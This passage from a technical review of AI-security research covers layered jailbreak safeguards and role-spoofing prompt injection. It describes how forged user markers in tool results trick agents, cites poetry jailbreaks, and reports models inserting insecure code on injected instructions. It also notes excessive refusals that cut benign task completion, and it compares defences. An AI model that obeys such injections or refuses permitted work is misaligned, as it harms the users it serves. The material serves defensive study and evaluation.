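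Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company and allow publication after a fixed period. It could also publish how long patches take, which outsiders currently have to guess.

### Layers of defence and the time they buy

Providers argue that no single safeguard has to be perfect. An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." If an attack has a 10% chance of passing each of three independent layers, it has only a 0.1% chance of passing all three:

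0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If every prompt that passes the first layer also passes the others, the chance is still 10%. Adding layers therefore helps to the extent that they fail on different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that layers can differ in this way. Their activation probe and a separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with the classifier blocked more attacks.

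They measured this on a fixed collection of jailbreaks, though. An attacker who can keep trying will look for the rare prompts that pass every layer. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Account limits help. If the provider closes each account after 20 attempts, an account has only about a 2% chance of success, so the attacker would need around 50 accounts on average.

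Critics reply that this only makes attacks harder. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan AI, told the New York Times that determined people can get around guardrails, sometimes without much effort. The article also describes researchers in Italy who got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing requests as poetry, which a list of forbidden symbols would not have stopped. Providers also leave some loopholes open because closing them would block legitimate work, such as testing a company's own network. Anyone blocked by a hosted model's safeguards can use an open-weight model instead and remove both its filters and much of its refusal training.

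I think critics are right that current guardrails mostly buy time, but that time can be valuable, as providers argue. An attacker who needs hours of skilled work for each new jailbreak is less dangerous than one who can copy a line from a website, provided the company detects and patches each jailbreak before it does much harm. According to Peng and colleagues, how much this helps depends on the kind of misuse. A fast patch can interrupt a project that needs many exchanges with the model over several weeks, but it comes too late if a single answer is enough to cause serious harm.

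## What retraining and internal detection carry over to new variants

A patch stays useful longer if it also stops variants that attackers haven't written yet. The Rapid Response experiments showed that a classifier trained on generated variants can stop new attacks of the same kind. Retraining the model or monitoring its activations might do more, because these methods change or check how the model determines who is speaking. Two studies from October 2026 tested these ideas on prompt injection. One found almost no transfer between two types of attack, while the other found that training on one attack method protected well against several others.

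### Closed models still accept an imitated user

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Ezra Edelman and three colleagues studied attacks that impersonate the user. They tested six commercial models, each on more than 100 random pairs of office tasks from AgentDojo. In each pair, the user asked for one task, and a tool result contained forged text asking for the other. The forged text made it look as though the first task was finished and the user had sent a new request. Its markers reached the model as ordinary tokens, so the tokenizer fix would not have stopped it.

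A plain success rate would have been hard to interpret. If a model ignores an injected request to delete a file, it may have recognised the impostor, or it may refuse to delete files for anyone. Edelman and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the real user asked for the attacker's task after the first one was finished. They then divided the injection's success rate by the control's:

ratio = rate when injected / rate when the user asks

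| Model | Injected (%) | User asks (%) | Ratio (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 103.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2 | 46.9 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7 | 66.6 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0 | 34.8 | 63.1 |

Four of the six models carried out injected tasks about as often as genuine requests. Claude Opus 5's ratio of injected to genuine completion rates is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error. Opus 5 completed fewer than a third of the attacker's tasks even when the real user requested them, so its high ratio doesn't mean that most attacks on it worked.

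The test favoured the attacker by allowing any characters in a tool result. AgentDojo normally returns results in YAML, a data format, and escapes special characters, which makes a forged conversation harder to write. With that default restored, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6%, but the attack didn't succeed on Opus 5. When the researchers switched to JSON, another common format, and escaped line breaks and quotation marks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. The YAML format had protected Opus 5, which wouldn't have depended on the format if it reliably recognised tool output.

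They also built a simpler test that drew the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool of actions, such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar. The attack succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five models and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's partial resistance apparently didn't extend to other settings, since its ratio on AgentDojo was 96.3%.

### An easy rule that ordinary training doesn't require

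In principle, a model could identify the speaker perfectly just by finding the latest reserved start token and reading the role label after it. Current chat models are transformers, and Edelman and colleagues proved that a very small transformer can do this.

Their construction also shows why training may produce a different rule. In simplified form, the network gives each position *j* in the conversation a score and reads the role at the position with the highest score:

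score(*j*) = κ*j* + β(*n* + *s* + η*f*)

Here *n* is 1 if the token is a role word such as "user" or "tool", *s* is 1 if a genuine start token comes just before it, and *f* is 1 if a look-alike marker does. The term κ*j* slightly favours later positions, and β is large enough to outweigh it. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the network gives look-alike markers.

Suppose a tool result contains a forged user label. If η is 0, the genuine tool label gets 2β and the forged one gets β, so the network assigns the role "tool". If η is 1, both get 2β, and the network assigns "user" because the forged label comes later.

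In a conversation without look-alike markers, *f* is always 0, so η has no effect. A network that treats forged markers as real and one that doesn't will therefore give identical answers, and training on such conversations can't favour the safe one. The proof shows that a network can perform perfectly on ordinary conversations and still fail completely on those with forged markers, though it doesn't establish that real models learn either rule.

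### Who said what?

Edelman and colleagues used a test called "Who Said What" to find out which cues real models use. They chose a few words that appeared only once in a conversation, asked the model whether the message containing them was a tool result, and compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No".

In one version, the researchers tested misleading content by putting several real messages inside a single message, without markers, so that a passage written by one speaker appeared under another's label. In the other, they tested false structure by filling every message with random web text, so that style didn't indicate the speaker, and adding forged markers.

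The models relied on different mixtures of cues. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by misleading content but failed when the structure was false. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with false structure. The researchers warn that the results can change with the wording of the question, so these comparisons don't establish a stable ranking.

### Training that moved the weakness

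Edelman and colleagues next trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations to see how such a mixture could develop. They sampled the tokens in user and tool messages from different distributions, so a message's content gave a clue to its source, much as style does in real text.

The training had three stages. In the first, 90% of conversations had no labels and 10% had labels with look-alike markers, a rough imitation of text found online. In the second, all conversations had genuine reserved tokens. In the third, half the conversations included messages whose content was typical of another speaker, and the model had to respond according to the true label.

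| Test | After the second stage | After training against misleading content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | Correct | Correct |
| Misleading content | Fooled | Correct |
| False structure | Correct | Fooled |
| Both together | Fooled | Still fooled, slightly less often |

The third stage fixed the weakness it targeted but created another. The model had mostly attended to nearby content, but after this stage it attended to the latest role label, whether the marker in front of that label was real or forged. Three-layer models behaved similarly.

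The result partly depends on the design, because the first stage taught the model that look-alike markers indicate speakers. A model that had never seen such markers would have been less likely to rely on them. Real training data does contain chat logs and documentation with role markers, but the 10% figure is the researchers' assumption.

The researchers checked the idea by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on the "Who Said What" task. They trained one copy on three kinds of misleading content and the other on four kinds of false structure, then tested both on attacks held out of training. The table gives the share of correct answers.

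| Test | Original (%) | Trained on content (%) | Trained on structure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| New misleading content | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Forged markers in six other formats | 0.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 |

Each copy resisted every new attack of the type it was trained on, so it had learned something general. But structure training gave no protection against misleading content, and content training helped only with markers in other formats. A provider that tested only new attacks of the type it had trained on would score 100% and miss the other weakness.

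The small model's results suggested that protection may not transfer and that training moves the weakness from one cue to the other. This experiment confirms only the first, because Qwen already scored 0% on false structure and training against misleading content couldn't make it worse there. The copies also learned to answer questions about authorship, which may not make them better at ignoring an injected command during a task.

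### Comparing the perceived role with the true one

The server can identify the true source of every message because it assembles the conversation. Edelman and colleagues used this to build a detector that flags any part of a tool result that the model internally treats as the user's words.

The first detection method was to ask the model who had sent a passage. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, it caught every injection with no false alarms in 1,000 clean conversations. But when the attacker's text also included an instruction to attribute every message to a tool, detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. The method also took a lot of extra computation.

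They then adapted the role probes of Ye and colleagues, training the probe to distinguish tool messages from the rest. They used whole conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens, instead of single passages of web text. To their surprise, this worked best. A likely reason is that random text has no style, so the probe can only learn from the model's own representation of who is speaking.

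The detector scores each token in a tool result and uses the highest score, so an attacker can't hide a forged message by surrounding it with harmless text, as they could if the detector averaged the scores.

On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of injections with no false alarms. The researchers compared four detectors at thresholds that allowed false-positive rates from 0 to 1%. Their probes outperformed both probes trained directly on realistic injections and the best of more than 100 probes built using Ye and colleagues' method. Probes trained only on misleading content did worse than those also trained on forged markers. The most successful detector was thus trained without any attacks, while those trained on attacks had some of the same trouble with transfer as the retrained models.

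The detector raised no false alarms on 2,156 clean samples from AgentDojo, the researchers' own test and a public set of agent conversations. If those samples were independent and typical of real use, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%, with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/2156)). At that rate, a service whose agents read a million tool results a day would have about 1,400 false alarms daily. Some harmless material, such as saved chats or manuals that quote role markers, could also be more likely to cause false alarms than these samples.

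The researchers counted only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, since a model can handle the others itself. They didn't test an attacker who searched for text that fooled the model but not the probe. The probe caught every injection that also told the model to lie about its source, but that instruction targeted the questioning method rather than the probe.

More fundamentally, the detector catches only impersonation. If a web page claims that installing a program is a necessary step, a model may obey while correctly perceiving the text as tool output, so the detector finds no mismatch between the perceived and true roles. The roles also match when a real user types a jailbreak, with or without a divider line.

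### Probes in a commercial product

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Edelman and colleagues call these linear probes, although Anthropic's account of its prompt injection tests doesn't explain how the probes work. The probes flag text that looks like an injected instruction, so they may also catch attacks that don't impersonate anyone.

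Anthropic tested the models in coding tasks against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade refined its attacks on earlier models and then made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The table gives results with extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes (%) | Successful attempts, with probes (%) | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
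| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | 2.09 | 23 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 8 | 11 |

The probes stopped about two-thirds of the successful attacks on Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but made little difference on Mythos 5. Without probes, the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was larger than the probes' effect on either model. In computer-use tasks, Opus 5 failed in one of 14 scenarios with or without them.

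In browser tasks, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Those safeguards combine the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so the probes' own effect can't be determined from this result. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the probes in this part of the card, so it is hard to weigh their benefit against the disruption to users.

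Edelman and colleagues got Opus 5 to carry out 29.7% of injected tasks, a much higher rate than Anthropic found. The absence of probes can't explain the difference, since Anthropic's rate without them was only 0.56%. The two groups used different attacks, tasks and software. Edelman and colleagues could write a whole forged conversation without escaping any characters, and their attack failed on Opus 5 in AgentDojo's default format. A model can therefore resist many attempts by a strong attacker in one setting and still fail often in another.

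### Marking the role on every token

A forged marker works because the model has to infer a token's role from the surrounding text. Several defences change the input to make each token's role clearer.

*LocalAlign* (2026) describes StruQ as using reserved tokens to separate trusted commands from untrusted data and training the model to follow only the commands. The attacker can't insert those tokens, but the model still has to apply the right boundary to all the text after them.

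Role embeddings instead add role information to every token. A model normally gives a word the same vector whether the user typed it or a web page contained it. A method called ISE adds a learned vector that differs between instructions and data. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) also lists AIR, which repeats the role information at every layer. A forged marker in a web page would then carry the same label as the rest of the page.

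Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, used a fixed rotation in place of a learned vector. They split each token's vector into pairs of numbers and, for data, turned every pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

The rotated vector has the same length as the original but is perpendicular to it, since *a*(−*b*) + *ba* = 0. The model can therefore separate the two versions of any word from the first layer onwards. The method adds no weights, but the model needs further training to use the rotation.

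The researchers trained six base models with 7 to 13 billion weights on ordinary instructions, with no attacks in the training data. They compared ASIDE with ISE and with a standard model that had special markers and a prompt explaining which text was data. The table gives average attack success on four sets of injections hidden in data.

| Test | Standard model (%) | ASIDE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
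| BIPIA, text | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ's test, in distribution | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| StruQ's test, out of distribution | 45 | 36 |

On average, ISE was almost indistinguishable from the standard model. Its role information was perfectly readable at the first layer, but in later layers it was about as hard to read as in the standard model.

Nearly all of ASIDE's improvement on the last test came from Qwen3 and Mistral. The average for the other four models fell only from about 50% to 49%, and attacks on Llama 2 7B became slightly more successful.

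Zverev and colleagues found causal evidence that the rotation helps block some attacks. When they gave the injected words instruction vectors instead of rotated ones and changed nothing else, the model obeyed those words almost twice as often. But many attacks still succeeded with the rotation in place, so marking every token correctly doesn't ensure that the model gives the mark enough weight. Genuine reserved tokens have the same problem.

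All these tests used fixed attacks and a single exchange. Edelman and colleagues also note that earlier papers on role embeddings reported better resistance but didn't test forged special tokens, the attack one might expect such embeddings to stop.

### Retraining on weak and strong attacks

SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to injected prompts. In each pair, one answer does the user's task and the other follows the injected instruction. Training raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second. Meta-SecAlign applies this approach to larger general-purpose models, according to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026).

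The results that *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports against fixed attacks look excellent. On Qwen3.6-27B, attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2% on AgentDojo and from 98.9% to 6.4% on SEP, a test with instructions hidden in data. Accuracy on ordinary tests fell by at most about two percentage points.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the same defence against attackers who revised their text after each failure. Sizhe Chen, the lead author, also led the work on StruQ and SecAlign. Three of the attackers used language models to search for or learn better wording, and two of these could make up to 800 attempts per case. The table also gives results for the group's new defence.

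| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | No defence (%) | Meta-SecAlign (%) | SecPO (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| SEP, genetic search, 800 attempts | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| SEP, tree search (TAP), 800 attempts | 100.0 | 90.1 | 12.5 |
| SEP, trained attacker (PISmith), 10 attempts | 98.1 | 94.0 | 1.8 |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, genetic search, 800 attempts | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |

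On AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign cut the success of fixed attacks by more than 90%. Against the genetic search, it blocked the attack in only two of the 80 cases. The fixed test measured resistance to a particular set of phrasings, which an attacker can change.

SecPO changed the training by using stronger attacks, which an automated search found by trying 240 versions against the model during training. It also changed the standard for measuring training progress.

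For an injected prompt, let *w* be the wanted answer and *l* the unwanted one. Let *P* be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and *P*₀ the probability that the original model does. Both defences try to increase this margin:

*m* = β[log(*P*(*w*) / *P*₀(*w*)) − log(*P*(*l*) / *P*₀(*l*))]

Each example's influence on training is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^*m*), so it shrinks as the margin *m* grows. Meta-SecAlign calculates *P*₀ from the injected prompt. The original model often follows injections, so the new model gets a large margin just by being less likely to follow them. SecPO calculates *P*₀ from the same prompt without the injection, so the new model is compared with the original model's behaviour on clean text.

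For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the new model gives both answers the same probability. Suppose also that the original model's log-probability is 50 higher for the unwanted answer on the injected prompt, and 50 higher for the wanted answer on the clean prompt. The margin is then +5 for Meta-SecAlign and −5 for SecPO. The push is 0.7% of its maximum for Meta-SecAlign and 99.3% for SecPO, even though the new model is equally likely to obey the injection in both cases.

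On Qwen, retraining with the stronger attacks alone reduced the genetic search's success on SEP from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new standard reduced it to 13.3%. Average scores on six ordinary tests stayed about the same, at 88.9% for the original model and 89.1% for SecPO.

The protection also extended beyond the search method used in training. All three attackers in the SEP tests used other methods, and the tests included agent tasks, which the training didn't. Chen and colleagues also tried instructions written on images, which weren't part of the training either. None succeeded within 1,600 attempts on any of three goals, whereas 77% to 100% succeeded against Meta-SecAlign.

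This transfer is much better than Edelman and colleagues found. That may be partly because the training data was more varied, since Edelman and colleagues trained each copy of Qwen on only three or four fixed kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues also trained the model to act correctly rather than to name the speaker. But their main results don't separate misleading content from forged markers, so they don't directly test transfer between those two types.

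They also switched off Qwen's reasoning during training and testing. The low rates may not hold with reasoning on, because Zhan and colleagues found that reasoning made another Qwen model more likely to obey forged markers written in ordinary tokens. A separate training method for reasoning models did benefit from the same stronger attacks. Its attack success rate on DTaP, a set of difficult agent tasks, fell from 48.4% to 15.5%, compared with 7.6% for SecPO without reasoning.

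The attacks that still worked against SecPO often presented the injected action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one case, the attacker wrote in a project's instructions that the tests would pass only if the model added some insecure code. The model fixed the user's problem and added the insecure code too. It also completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks on DTaP, so checking only whether the task was done would have missed those attacks.

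### What a fair test of a patch needs

The patch's developer should test it on attacks kept out of training, and these should differ from the training attacks in more than wording. This matters because each retrained copy of Qwen was perfect on new attacks of one type but poor on those of the other. For a patch against a divider line, the test could include other separators, plain headings, the same instructions without a separator, long repetitions and forged role markers. *LocalAlign* reports results on familiar and unfamiliar data separately, so good results on the first can't hide poor ones on the second.

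The tester also has to be able to adapt to the patch. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Milad Nasr and others found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic cites the same work when it warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore lets the attacker know the defence's rules.

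Testing a defense against one adaptive attacker may not be enough, because different methods expose different weaknesses. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used six and reported the highest success rate among them. An average would be misleading, since a real attacker can choose the method that works best.

Each attack needs repeated trials, the same number before and after the patch. A few sample outputs, such as those offered for the neuron correction against repeated tokens, can't establish a rate. The report should also give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. With probes on, Opus 5 failed in 0.18% of coding attempts. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts in each would have broken about 12 of the 40. Attacks succeeded in only four, so a few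 scenarios were much weaker than the overall rate suggests.

Measured success rates also depend on how replies are judged. SEP's official rule counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the reply. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 replies by hand and found 67 false successes under this rule, often because the word appeared inside a longer one. When they required agreement from nine judgments by three language models, they found no errors in the same sample.

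Finally, the tester should compare how many harmless prompts the system blocks before and after the patch, because a model can look secure by refusing too much. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* links training against attacks to shortcuts that cause false refusals. Chen and colleagues found that Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks in AgentDyn, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and attributed much of Opus 5's lower score to excessive refusals.

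The harmless prompts used to test a patch against dividers and role markers should include text that resembles the trigger, such as Markdown tables, code comments, server logs, saved chats and documentation about chat templates. The sample also has to be large, because a patch that blocks none of 1,000 such prompts could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%.
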